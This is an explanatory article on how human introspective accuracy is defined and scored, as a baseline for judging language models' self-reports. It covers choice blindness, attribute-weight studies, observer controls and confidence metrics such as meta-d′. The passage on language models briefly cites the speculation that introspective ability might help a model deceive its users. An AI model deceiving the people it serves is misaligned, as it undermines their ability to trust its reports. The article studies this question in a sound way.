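# Individual differences in human introspective accuracy as a baseline for evaluating AI

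## What is introspective accuracy, and how can it be scored?

Introspection is forming a judgment about one's own current or very recent mental states or processes, by a route that outsiders cannot use. A person who notices that she is bored, or only half sure of an answer, is introspecting. Introspective accuracy is how closely such a self-report matches an independent measure of the thing reported. People differ in it, and psychologists have spent decades trying to measure these differences. More recently, AI researchers have begun to ask how accurately language models describe their own reasoning and inner states. Whether human scores are a good baseline for the models depends on what those scores measure.

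### What counts as introspection

Philosophers have no agreed definition of introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three minimal conditions that almost every account includes. The process must produce judgments that are about mental matters rather than the outside world (the mentality condition), about one's own mind only (the first-person condition), and about what is happening now or has only just happened (the temporal proximity condition). Learning from a mirror that you look angry doesn't qualify, since anyone else in the room could learn it the same way. Remembering yesterday's bad mood doesn't qualify either, because it happened too long ago.

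Accounts differ on what else introspection requires. Many philosophers require the judgment to be direct, meaning that the person does not infer it from evidence about the world. Many also require it to detect a state that already existed. Some require it to take effort, which would exclude any monitoring that the mind does constantly in the background. The detection requirement matters most for scoring, because someone who silently says "I am now talking to myself" makes the statement true by saying it. They could keep a perfect record this way without any skill at observation.

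### What there is to check a report against

To score a self-report, a researcher needs a ground truth, an independent measure of the state or process the person describes. The quality of the available measure depends heavily on whether the person is reporting the reasons for a choice, their chance of being right, a momentary experience or a feeling.

Nobody can look up the reasons for a choice, but a researcher who has seen enough choices can estimate them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to choose between two homes to rent, 100 times over, with nine attributes listed for each home (size, kitchen quality, nearby traffic and so on). They then fitted a mathematical model to each person's choices. In its standard form the model gives each home a value

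V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is the home's standing on one attribute, scaled from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight that this person puts on that attribute. The home with the higher V should win. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best reproduce what the person actually chose. Someone who keeps taking the large home with the bad kitchen might come out with 0.75 for size and 0.20 for kitchens. The researchers then ask her how much she cared about each attribute and correlate her nine answers with the nine fitted weights. They also fitted versions with shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute, and this turned out to matter: only 40% of participants used the full weighing method.

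The ground truth is itself an estimate, from a model that assumes, for instance, that a person's weights stayed the same through all 100 choices. Morris and colleagues argue that any misfit adds noise, so true accuracy is probably higher than measured accuracy. That seems right if the misfit is random, but less so if the model and the person's picture of herself simplify her choices in the same way. "Very recent" is also a loose description of the choices, because participants had to wait seven seconds before each one, so the first was at least eleven minutes old by the time they reported their reasons. Still, this estimate is better than what many older experiments offered, including some behind Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 argument that people have little access to the causes of their behaviour. Those experiments compared two groups, which shows what influenced people on average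 but not what influenced any one person.

When people state how confident they are in an answer, researchers can check their confidence against about the best ground truth available, the correct answer. This takes many questions, because someone who is 70% confident should still be wrong about 30 times in 100. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, warn against the simpler method of asking people how good they are, because it presupposes the insight it is supposed to measure. Asked "How is your memory compared to what it was one year ago?", a person with a good memory who knows it will give a high rating, but so may a person with a poor memory who hasn't noticed.

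Momentary experience is whatever was in the person's mind at a given moment, such as an image, a phrase or an itch. Reports of it have no ground truth to be scored against. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no widely accepted measure can confirm or overrule them, and in medicine no behavioural or physiological sign of pain generally overrides the patient's own report. Indirect evidence can sometimes support a report. In a 1978 experiment that the encyclopedia describes, people judged whether pairs of letters were in alphabetical order and then described how they had done it. When they reported running through the letters in between, their response times rose with the number of letters, but when they reported that the answer had come automatically, they were fast regardless of the distance between the letters. This is decent evidence that the reports were true. But the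 test works because running through letters takes time, and it is hard to think of a similar timing test for whether the letters came to mind as sounds or as pictures.

Feelings pose a different problem. There are many candidate measures, including facial muscle activity and skin conductance, but researchers disagree about how far to trust them. Jolly, Farrens and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering Individual Emotional States from Sparse Ratings Using Collaborative Filtering*, hold that no current method can objectively and reliably track a person's emotional state. *Emotional valence sensing using a wearable facial EMG device* is about reading emotion from facial muscles, yet it calls self-report the current gold standard, while listing its biases. *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* gives a theoretical reason for prioritising self-report. According to the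 theory of constructed emotion, people build emotions by categorising very varied sensations, so the same feeling can accompany quite different facial expressions and bodily responses, and a mismatch between face and report does not show that the report is wrong. This may be correct, but it leaves nothing to score the report against.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring quantitative measures in metacognition of emotion*, tried to get around this by building a ground truth from each person's own comparisons. Thirty-two people saw 20 mildly pleasant pictures in pairs, 380 pairs in all, and picked the one that stirred the stronger positive emotion. The researchers used these choices to place the pictures on a scale for each person. They later showed single pictures and asked whether each one stirred more or less positive emotion than the middle of that person's range. This method gives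 right and wrong answers, but they come from the same person's earlier reports, so someone who misreads her feelings in the same way every time would still score very well.

How far a researcher may overrule a person's account therefore varies too. In *Introspection*, an encyclopedia entry on the cognitive science of the subject, Sackur (2026) writes that when a person's account conflicts with the best outside model of the mental process, the consensus is to trust the model. That rule is workable for choices and confidence, but current practice for pain is closer to trusting the person's account over the model.

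### Accurate reports without introspection

Even with a solid ground truth, people can score well without introspecting. A woman who reports that rent mattered when she chose a flat is probably right, but she could know this simply because rent matters to nearly everyone. Or she may remember that she took the cheaper flat nine times out of ten and infer that rent mattered, as an observer could. Morris and colleagues liken introspection to hearing a song in your head, and this kind of inference to concluding that there must be one because you have been humming it.

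An observer control tests for this. The researcher shows a second group the subject's behaviour and asks them to guess the answers to the same questions. Morris and colleagues gave each observer the complete set of choices made by one "decider" and paid the observers, but not the deciders, for accuracy. Lack of effort is therefore unlikely to explain observers doing worse. Observers have the same general knowledge as deciders and can draw the same inferences, so if deciders still do better, they must have had information that the observers lacked.

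Philosophers call having that extra information "privileged access". *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger. You feel your own hunger, while other people have to infer it from your face, your words or a physiological measurement.

In a hypothetical test, a subject answers 100 two-option questions about her own choices, such as whether rent or location counted for more, and gets 70 right. She would get about 50 right by guessing. An observer who has seen all her choices then answers the same questions.

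If the observer also scores 70, general knowledge and attention to the subject's behaviour are enough to explain her whole score. The subject may still have introspected, but the test gives no evidence that she did.

Suppose the observer gets 50, the score expected from guessing. The outside evidence didn't help, so the subject's extra 20 points must come from another source. If she knew some answers and guessed the rest, her score of 70 means she knew 40 and guessed 60, getting 30 of those right.

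Her own score is 70 both times. The length of the test also matters. With 100 questions, luck typically shifts the gap between two such scores by about 7 points, so a gap of 20 is hard to dismiss as luck. With ten questions, luck typically shifts it by about 21 points, so the same gap, 7 right against 5, means very little.

The control has weaknesses. A lazy or badly informed observer makes any subject look introspective. And when a subject beats a good observer, the result shows that she knows something extra but doesn't show how she learned it. She might remember flats she turned down years ago, or have a theory about herself ("I can't stand small rooms"). Morris and colleagues looked for signs of these alternatives. Observers who were demographically similar to their decider, and so more likely to share such theories, did no better than other observers. Deciders with more experience of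 choosing homes or films were no more accurate than those with less. The researchers think introspection is the more likely explanation, but they accept that their data do not rule out the alternatives.

Privileged access also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows the analogy of a person looking into a kaleidoscope, who has a view nobody else has but may still get the colours wrong because she is colour-blind and doesn't know it.

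### Language models and their self-reports

A language model is a computer program that produces text using patterns it has learned from very large amounts of text. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, the data pass through many layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections (the weights) to reduce the model's mistakes. The internal activations are the numbers the units produce while the model processes a particular text. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed from one conversation to the next, while the activations change with every word. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples, usually to change how the model behaves. Researchers with access to a model can record and alter its activations, which gives them a possible ground truth that psychologists do not have for people.

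People who oversee a model want to be able to ask why it did something and get a true answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, suggests that answers grounded in a model's internal processes could make its behaviour more transparent to users, and adds, more speculatively, that the same ability might help a model deceive them. Some people also care about self-reports because of model welfare. If a model has states that matter morally, its reports are one of the few possible sources of evidence for them, but only if the reports are connected to something inside the model.

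General knowledge is an even bigger problem with models than with people, because models learn from text in which humans often describe their own minds. A model can also describe itself correctly by repeating a fact from its training, without inspecting its own workings. Lindsey's example is a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard design). Tests for privileged access in models have given mixed results so far, according to the overview in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

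### What a score means

Suppose a job applicant types 60 words a minute, which is faster than 80% of the other applicants, but the job requires 70. She does well by a norm-referenced standard, which compares her with other people, but fails a criterion-referenced one, which compares her with a level fixed beforehand. The Center for Assessment's *Norm-referenced and Criterion-referenced Interpretation of Test Results* makes the same distinction.

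"Human level" can mean several things even within the norm-referenced approach. If ten people score 40, 45, 50, 50, 55, 55, 60, 65, 90 and 90 out of 100 on a test of self-report, their average is 60. A model that scores 58 is below that average but beats six of the ten people, because the two highest scores pull the average up. A percentile is the share of a comparison group that a score exceeds, so the model is at the 60th percentile. In New Learning Online's *Popham on the Types of Test*, a student at the 90th percentile has a better result than 90% of the norm group. The ideal score of 100 is a separate standard, which none of the ten people reaches.

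An examiner can set a criterion at any score. If the examiner requires 80, the model and eight of the ten people fail, and they would still fail no matter who else took the test. The model's percentile, however, depends on who else took it. Without the two people who scored 90, the model's 58 would have beaten six people out of eight instead of six out of ten, and it would also have been above average.

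## How well do people know the reasons for their own choices?

The best-known answer in psychology is that people hardly know their reasons at all. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people explain a choice or a judgment by working out a plausible reason, not by looking back at what went on in their minds. On this view, their explanations are right only when the plausible reason happens to be the real one. More recent experiments suggest that people know their reasons better than this, at least for some kinds of choice. They also show how much individuals differ, which the 1977 studies could not.

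### The 1977 experiments

Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to choose the best-quality pair from four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, and to explain their choice. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. A larger study, with 378 people and four different nightgowns, also found a preference for the right-hand end. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the clothes.

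In another study, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs and then did a word association task. Some of the pairs were cues for particular answers. For example, a student who had learned "ocean-moon" was expected to be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight cues doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

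When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. The detailed results don't support interpreting this as partial awareness. Across the target words, the number of students who said the cue had swayed them ranged from 0% to 244% of the number the researchers estimated it had swayed.

Nisbett and Wilson also described the word-pair study to observers who had not taken part and asked them how likely each cue was to affect each answer. The observers' guesses resembled the students' own reports. Both were slightly worse than useless, in that they had a small negative correlation with the real effects. (A correlation runs from 1, when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, through 0, when they are unrelated, to −1, when one rises as the other falls.)

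Nisbett and Bellows ran the fullest comparison with observers. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether the file described the applicant as attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and then said how much each detail had affected each judgment. Observers, who never saw the file, answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

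| Judgment | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathetic | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers were accurate only about their judgments of intelligence, where observers did just as well (0.98). It is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem clever, so readers didn't need introspection to report it. Both groups did badly on the other three judgments, so there was no accuracy for introspection to explain. They also made much the same mistakes, which suggests that they were drawing on the same beliefs about what sways people.

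Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a person's report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

### Criticisms of the early studies

These experiments can't tell us how often people are wrong about their reasons in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson openly said that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. (They added that their own predictions about what would influence people turned out no better than their subjects' reports.)

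The right answer in the stocking study is also unclear. One of the commentaries published with Newell and Shanks's *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) argues that position may not have caused the choices. Perhaps people worked from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it was as good as the last. With four identical pairs, anyone following this rule ends up with the rightmost pair and is correct to say that she didn't choose it for its position. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a similar explanation, that shoppers habitually hold off choosing until they have seen everything. I don't think this makes the shoppers' explanations entirely right, since anyone who credited a better knit or weave was still wrong.

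*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more philosophical objection to the same study. It argues that the researchers asked about the causes of a decision, when the proper target of introspection is the process of deciding. This may well defend introspection as philosophers define it, but it is less helpful for judging whether to believe an explanation like "I took this pair because of the weave".

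Comparing groups is a problem here too. If a cue raises the share of students who say "Tide" from 10% to 20%, about half of those who say it would have said it anyway, so the student who attributed his answer to his mother's shopping may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that their subjects may often have been correct in naming some other factor as more important, and that some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Each correlation in the job-applicant study is based on only five details, so chance could change it a lot. The correlations also use averages over all the readers, which would hide any reader who was unusually good at identifying what influenced her.

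By the late 1980s the debate had stalled. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) quotes the psychologist White, who thought the original proposal untestable. White argued that nobody had clearly defined the difference between a mental process and its product.

### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and their colleagues avoided part of this problem by creating situations in which a person's explanation could not be true. For *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome* (2005), they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on three of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

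People noticed only 13% of these swaps straight away, or 26% if we include everyone who said afterwards that they had noticed something. The researchers call this failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for the rejected option "choice blindness". Most people went on to explain a choice they had never made, which is a clear case of confabulation, a sincere but false explanation of one's own behaviour. The similarity of the two faces made no significant difference to detection. People who could take as long as they liked to choose detected 36% of the swaps, compared with 20% for those who had two or five seconds.

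In the 2006 paper, Johansson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people, who detected 27.5% of the swaps. They found very few differences between 163 explanations of swapped choices and 228 explanations of real ones when they counted different kinds of words and used a statistical method to compare the texts' meanings. One person, holding a photograph of the woman they had rejected, said that "the eyes were very big and beautiful".

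The experiment shows that a fluent, specific and confident explanation can be entirely false, so these qualities are a poor guide to whether someone is introspecting. It is weaker evidence that people also make up their reasons for real choices. Their explanations of real choices resemble their explanations of choices they didn't make, but true and false explanations of a preference for a face would both be about eyes, hair and smiles.

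The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) had people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the containers and asked them to sample their choice again. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. A 2026 study, described in a later section, tried the method on language models and on the people who label their training data.

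Some people in choice blindness experiments may notice that their choice was swapped without saying so. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence of this from people's pupils and behaviour. If they do notice, the usual detection rates partly measure willingness to contradict an experimenter.

The averages also hide large differences between people. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people were each tested with three swaps of neutral faces. They detected 34% of the swaps on average, but 27 people caught none and eight caught all three. If everyone had had the same 34% chance of catching each swap, about 17 would have caught none and only two or three would have caught them all.

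Some of this extra spread probably comes from suspicion, because a person who catches one trick will look out for the next. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, detection rose from 35% on the first manipulation to 47% on the third. Detection also depends on the situation. When the same 60 people chose between sad faces, they caught only 18% of the swaps, and one person caught all three.

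### Better performance with a guided interview

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues tested whether people could do better with help in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013). They repeated the face experiment with 30 students. For most of the swapped choices, the experimenter handed over the photograph and asked for reasons in the usual way. For one swapped choice per student, the photograph stayed face down while an interviewer spent 17 to 45 minutes leading the student back through the choice.

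The student first recalled the scene, including how the question sounded and how the two pictures looked, and then described what happened step by step, answering prompts such as "When you see the pictures, what happens?". The interviewer never asked why the student made the choice, and steered them back to that particular choice if they drifted into general explanations. The student turned the photograph over only after giving this description.

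Students detected 80% of the swaps after an interview, against 33% without one, even though the interviewed students had waited far longer to see the photograph. These figures use a generous definition of detection, which includes some students who at first said they had noticed nothing but picked out the swapped photograph once they knew about the trick. The figures for immediate detection alone are 32% and 10%. The interviewer also knew which photographs were swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues defend this by saying that the interviewer never suggested anything about the faces, which they could check in the recordings, but a repeat with an interviewer who didn't know would be more convincing.

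A bigger problem is that spotting a swap requires remembering a face, which a person can do without knowing why she liked it. The researchers attribute the higher detection rate to the interviews, which made students recall the two faces repeatedly. They argue that descriptions based on such reliable memories are probably reliable too. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They suggest one test, recording eye movements to see whether someone who says "I looked at the left face first" really did.

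Still, the experiment shows that people usually report much less than they can retrieve. Typical performance on this task is about 33% and assisted performance about 80%, so anyone who quotes a "human" score should say which one it is. The skill also did not seem to transfer, since students who had been interviewed were no better at detecting later swaps on their own.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that their studies did not rule out accurate introspection. They said that testing whether people could be accurate would require steps such as telling them in advance to watch their own thinking and coaching them in introspection.

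### Choices with a measurable answer

The strongest evidence that people often know their reasons comes from Morris and colleagues, who fitted a model to each person's 100 choices, as described in the previous section. Their five studies included 1,144 Americans, with 723 making choices and 421 acting as observers. Two studies used hypothetical rental homes, one with the same set of choices for everyone and one with a new set for each person. A third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked, so their choices had a small consequence.

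The researchers correlated reported weights with fitted ones and also asked each person how she made her choices. People can simplify the choice by considering only one attribute, by treating every attribute they care about as equally important, or by noting only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. These shortcuts combine with the full weighing method to give six possible methods, so a person guessing at random would name the right one about 17% of the time.

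| Study | People | Mean correlation | Mean without single-attribute choosers | Named the right method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for all | 237 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Homes, different choices | 251 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 235 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

Some of these high correlations could come from people who used a single attribute, since someone who decides on size alone scores a perfect 1 just by saying so. About half the people in the homes studies, and 15% in the film study, did use only one. Excluding them lowers the averages only a little, as the table shows. A stricter check uses only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, so that people get no credit for knowing which attributes they ignored. The averages then fall to 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films. People therefore do know how they weight attributes, though their knowledge is fairly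 rough for films.

Participants knew less about their methods. They named the right method two to three times as often as chance would predict, but more than half still named the wrong one. Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring. When the researchers ran their analysis on simulated choosers whose methods they knew, it identified the right shortcuts for only 80–90% of them, so a participant who knew their own method could still have been marked wrong.

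Two features of the design probably raised people's measured accuracy. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it. They also excluded about a fifth of the original 900 recruits, for reasons such as failing comprehension questions or admitting to paying little attention. The results therefore fall somewhere between typical performance and the best that people can do.

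The observers did worse than the people they watched. Their average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which was lower than people's own by 0.17 and 0.25. For homes, people's own reports accounted for twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as observers' reports did, and for films, five times as much. People were also 24–35% more likely than observers to name the right method, although the statistical evidence for that difference is weaker.

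People were more accurate about homes than about films, but their advantage over observers was larger for films. An observer can come close to a good score on homes just by watching, so a raw correlation of 0.80 greatly overstates how much introspection contributed. This matters for comparisons with AI. Researchers have since given language models a similar attribute-weight task, which a later section covers.

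Specialists did not expect people to do this well. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Senior faculty were furthest off, at 0.32. Yet they all together predicted that 36% of people would report their method correctly, which was almost exactly right. The experts were too pessimistic only about how well people know their weights, a kind of self-knowledge that the 1977 paper had made widely known as poor.

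### Differences between people

Individual scores in these studies ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, so the averages summarize them poorly. This is especially true for homes, where many people scored close to 1 because they had used a single attribute and said so. People who did worse than chance, with correlations below zero, tended to give higher ratings to the attributes that had influenced their choices less.

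People's measured accuracy differs partly because some ways of choosing are easier to report than others, the model fits some people's choices better, and some people understood the questions better. Together these factors explained at most about a quarter of the differences in accuracy about weights, and as little as 3.5% in one study.

The researchers then tested what else might predict accuracy. Participants filled in questionnaires about introspection, including one on self-reflection and insight, and took tests of attention and reasoning ability. None of these measures predicted accuracy about either weights or methods after correction for the number of comparisons, and none showed a strong or consistent relationship without it. Age, race and gender made no consistent difference either.

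Perhaps the most useful of these results is that the introspection questionnaires did not predict how accurately people described their choices. Researchers therefore can't find good introspectors by asking people how insightful they are. The reasoning test did not predict accuracy either, which suggests that the task does not simply measure intelligence.

Noise could explain all of these failures. Each person's correlation is noisy because it rests on only nine pairs of numbers, a problem that a later section takes up. If most of the spread were noise, nothing could predict it. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the way to find out is to test the same people twice. They also suggest that people may differ in how much attention they pay to their own thinking while they choose, which none of their measures captured directly. Until someone runs the repeat test, the range of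 scores is good evidence that people performed very differently on one occasion, but much weaker evidence that some people are consistently better at this over time.

### Why both sets of results can stand

In the 1977 studies, people reported on influences they had no reason to suspect, such as the position of a pair of stockings. Morris and colleagues asked people about attributes they had seen 100 times in a labelled table. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that reports would be accurate when the real influences were easy to bring to mind and plausible as causes. Size and kitchen quality meet both conditions. A person can know well that she cares more about size than about kitchens without knowing that she favours whatever she looks at last.

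The results conflict on whether people know their own weights better than observers do. By 1977 there was some evidence that people could report their weights, mostly from stockbrokers and clinical psychologists. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that these professionals were repeating rules from their training. They called for studies comparing such reports with what people would say about someone else's weights, and thought these might show little or no awareness. In 2025, observers who saw every choice provided a demanding version of that comparison, and people were still clearly more accurate about their own weights. The people in these studies were therefore aware of their weights by the definition Nisbett and Wilson proposed.

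The outcomes may differ partly because the job-applicant study averaged everyone together. Beliefs that everyone shares can predict an average person's reasons quite well, but they are much less useful for predicting that one woman cares only about traffic while her neighbour cares only about size. Testing whether people know this about themselves requires fitting a model to each person.

Nisbett and Wilson always accepted that people have private knowledge of what they are attending to, what they intend and how they have reacted in the past, and they counted this as knowledge of mental contents. They could have replied that the choosers' advantage might come from this knowledge. It is hard to say whether knowing how much weight you give each factor is knowledge of a content or of a process, and White complained that nobody had clearly distinguished the two.

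Choice blindness is also compatible with the newer results. Someone who forgets which of two strangers' faces they picked a few seconds ago may still be able to describe what generally attracts them over 100 choices. The newer studies also did not test for hidden influences like the position effect in the stocking study. Morris and colleagues randomised which home appeared on which side and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time, so neither the participants nor the researchers would have noticed a mild preference for the right. They propose an experiment that would combine the two traditions. Subtle visual cues can shift how people weigh attributes, so a researcher could introduce one partway through and ask people whether, and how, their choices had changed.

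## How well can people tell when they are right?

People can say how likely their answers are to be right, as well as give reasons for them. They are moderately good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and some people are much better at it than others.

In the standard experiment, a person makes a few hundred simple judgments and rates her confidence after each one. She might say which of two flashes was brighter, or whether a word was on a list she studied earlier. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* (Fleming and Dolan, 2012) quotes a scale that Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow used in the nineteenth century. It ran from 0, for so little preference that "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all", to 3. Some researchers now ask people to bet on their answers instead, because people have little reason to report their confidence honestly if nothing depends on it.

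### Calibration, sensitivity and bias

Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. To measure it, a researcher might collect the answers that a person called 80% certain and check whether about 80% of them were correct. Often fewer than 80% are correct. According to *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), decades of research suggest that people are overconfident in most domains.

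Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, and metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their errors. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) imagine a person who is 100% confident in every correct answer and 99% confident in every error. Her sensitivity is perfect, since anyone could use her ratings to pick out the errors, but her calibration is terrible, since the answers she calls 99% certain are always wrong.

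Metacognitive bias is a general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings, whether or not the answers are right. Two people may be equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones even if one gives much higher ratings. *Gender and anxiety reveal distinct computational sources of underconfidence* (2026), an analysis of data from 1,447 people, links low confidence to both gender and anxiety. Bias is easy to measure on any scale, but measuring calibration requires ratings that are probabilities. An average rating of 4 out of 6 can show that someone is more confident than another person, but not that she is overconfident.

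A single score can mix these properties up. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and an error as 0, so lower is better. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the example of a woman who gets 60% of her answers right, and who states 90% for every right answer and 80% for every wrong one. Her Brier score is

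0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.262

A person who is equally accurate but reports 60% confidence every time scores 0.24, which is better, even though those ratings don't help identify which answers are wrong.

### Scoring sensitivity

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 100 two-option questions and get 70 right. After each answer, they say whether they are confident or unsure.

| | Anna | Ben |
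|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 56 | 42 |
| Confident and wrong | 9 | 15 |
| Unsure and right | 14 | 28 |
| Unsure and wrong | 21 | 15 |

Anna is confident in 56 of her 70 right answers (0.80) and 9 of her 30 wrong answers (0.30). Researchers call these rates her type-2 hit rate and type-2 false-alarm rate. A type-1 judgment is about the world, and a type-2 judgment is about one's own answer. Ben's type-2 hit rate is 0.60 and his type-2 false-alarm rate is 0.50.

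To draw a type-2 curve, put the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. Plot the person's point, then join it with straight lines to the corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The area underneath measures sensitivity. With a single cut-off between "confident" and "unsure", it is

area = (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2

which comes to 0.75 for Anna and 0.55 for Ben. If you picked one of Anna's right answers and one of her errors at random, there would be a 75% chance that she was more confident in the right one, counting ties as half. Someone who chose her ratings at random would get 0.5. A scale with more steps gives more cut-offs, and so more points and a smoother curve.

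Fleming and Lau prefer this area to a correlation between confidence and correctness, because bias in confidence ratings distorts the correlation. Someone who gave almost every answer a low rating would get a poor correlation even if she knew very well which answers were wrong.

### Correcting for task performance

Anna and Ben are easy to compare because they are equally accurate. If they weren't, the area would be biased towards whoever found the questions easier. Someone who guesses every time gets half her answers right by luck, and she couldn't tell which ones even with perfect self-knowledge. As the questions get easier, she guesses less, so she has more evidence to use when she rates her confidence. In the standard model, someone who makes the best possible use of her evidence gets an area of about 0.58 if she is right 60% of the time, 0.67 at 70%, and 0.86 at 90%.

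Kruger and Dunning famously found that the worst performers on a test misjudge their own performance the most. Fleming and Lau point out, however, that poor performers should give noisier ratings even if they are as self-aware as everyone else. They may also be less self-aware, but asking each person for one overall rating can't show whether they are.

The usual correction comes from signal detection theory. Suppose the task is to say whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Each display produces an internal signal, which the theory treats as a number. Rightward displays tend to produce higher numbers than leftward ones, but random noise shifts every signal up or down, so over many displays the signals form two overlapping bell curves. The person answers "right" whenever the signal is above some dividing line. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations,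 is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). A larger d′ means less overlap and fewer mistakes. A researcher can work it out from the answers:

d′ = z(share of rightward displays called "right") − z(share of leftward displays called "right")

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.7) is 0.524. If Anna and Ben are each correct 70% of the time in both directions, each has a d′ of z(0.7) − z(0.3), which is 0.524 − (−0.524), or about 1.05.

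Confidence depends on how far the signal falls from the dividing line, because a signal far to one side is strong evidence, while one close to the line leaves the person almost guessing. An ideal observer is confident whenever the signal is far enough away. With a d′ of 1.05, an ideal observer who was confident on 60 answers out of 100 would be right on about 47 of those 60. Ben does worse than this and Anna does better.

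In 2012 Maniscalco and Lau, whose web page *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'* explains the method, introduced a way to put a number on this. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the person actually gave. For each value of d′ an ideal observer has one type-2 curve, and the curves for different values never cross, so only one of them passes through Ben's point. It is the curve for a d′ of about 0.44. Anna's point lies on the curve for about 2.3. The M-ratio compares these values with the d′ they achieved on the task itself:

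M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

This gives about 0.4 for Ben and 2.2 for Anna. The M-ratio is the most common measure of metacognitive efficiency, or metacognitive sensitivity relative to task performance.

A person with an M-ratio of 1 uses all the evidence behind her answers when she rates her confidence. If her ratio is below 1, she loses some of that evidence. In Fleming and Lau's terms, a person with a ratio of 0.4 loses about 60% of it. A ratio of 0 means that her confidence is unrelated to whether she is right, and a negative ratio means that she is more confident when she is wrong.

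Anna's ratio can be higher than an ideal observer's because the ideal observer sets a limit only if she rates her confidence on the same evidence that she used to answer. When Anna was unsure, she was right on just 14 of 35 questions. If she had switched all 35 answers, her total would have been 77 instead of 70. Unless this was luck, she knew something when she gave her ratings that she hadn't used when she answered. Perhaps she noticed some of her slips a moment too late. Servajean and Servajean accept that people can gather such extra evidence, and Fleming and Dolan describe a model of decisions that includes it.

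Something similar may explain a result in *Blind Insight* (2014). In that experiment, 33 people showed no ability to tell grammatical items from ungrammatical ones, so by the standard model their confidence should have been useless too. Yet they were right about as often as chance when they had some confidence in an answer, and less often than chance when they called it a guess. Their confidence therefore held a little information about which answers were right.

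The M-ratio largely, but not completely, corrects for task performance. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on data from tasks of varying difficulty. From the hardest questions to the easiest, the type-2 area rose by an average of 2.3 standard deviations, while the M-ratio fell by about 0.2. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ instead of dividing corrects less well, since the difference fell by about 0.6. The M-ratio also rose slightly when Rahnev recoded people's ratings to make them look more confident, which matters when comparing a cautious group with a bold one.

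### How much people differ

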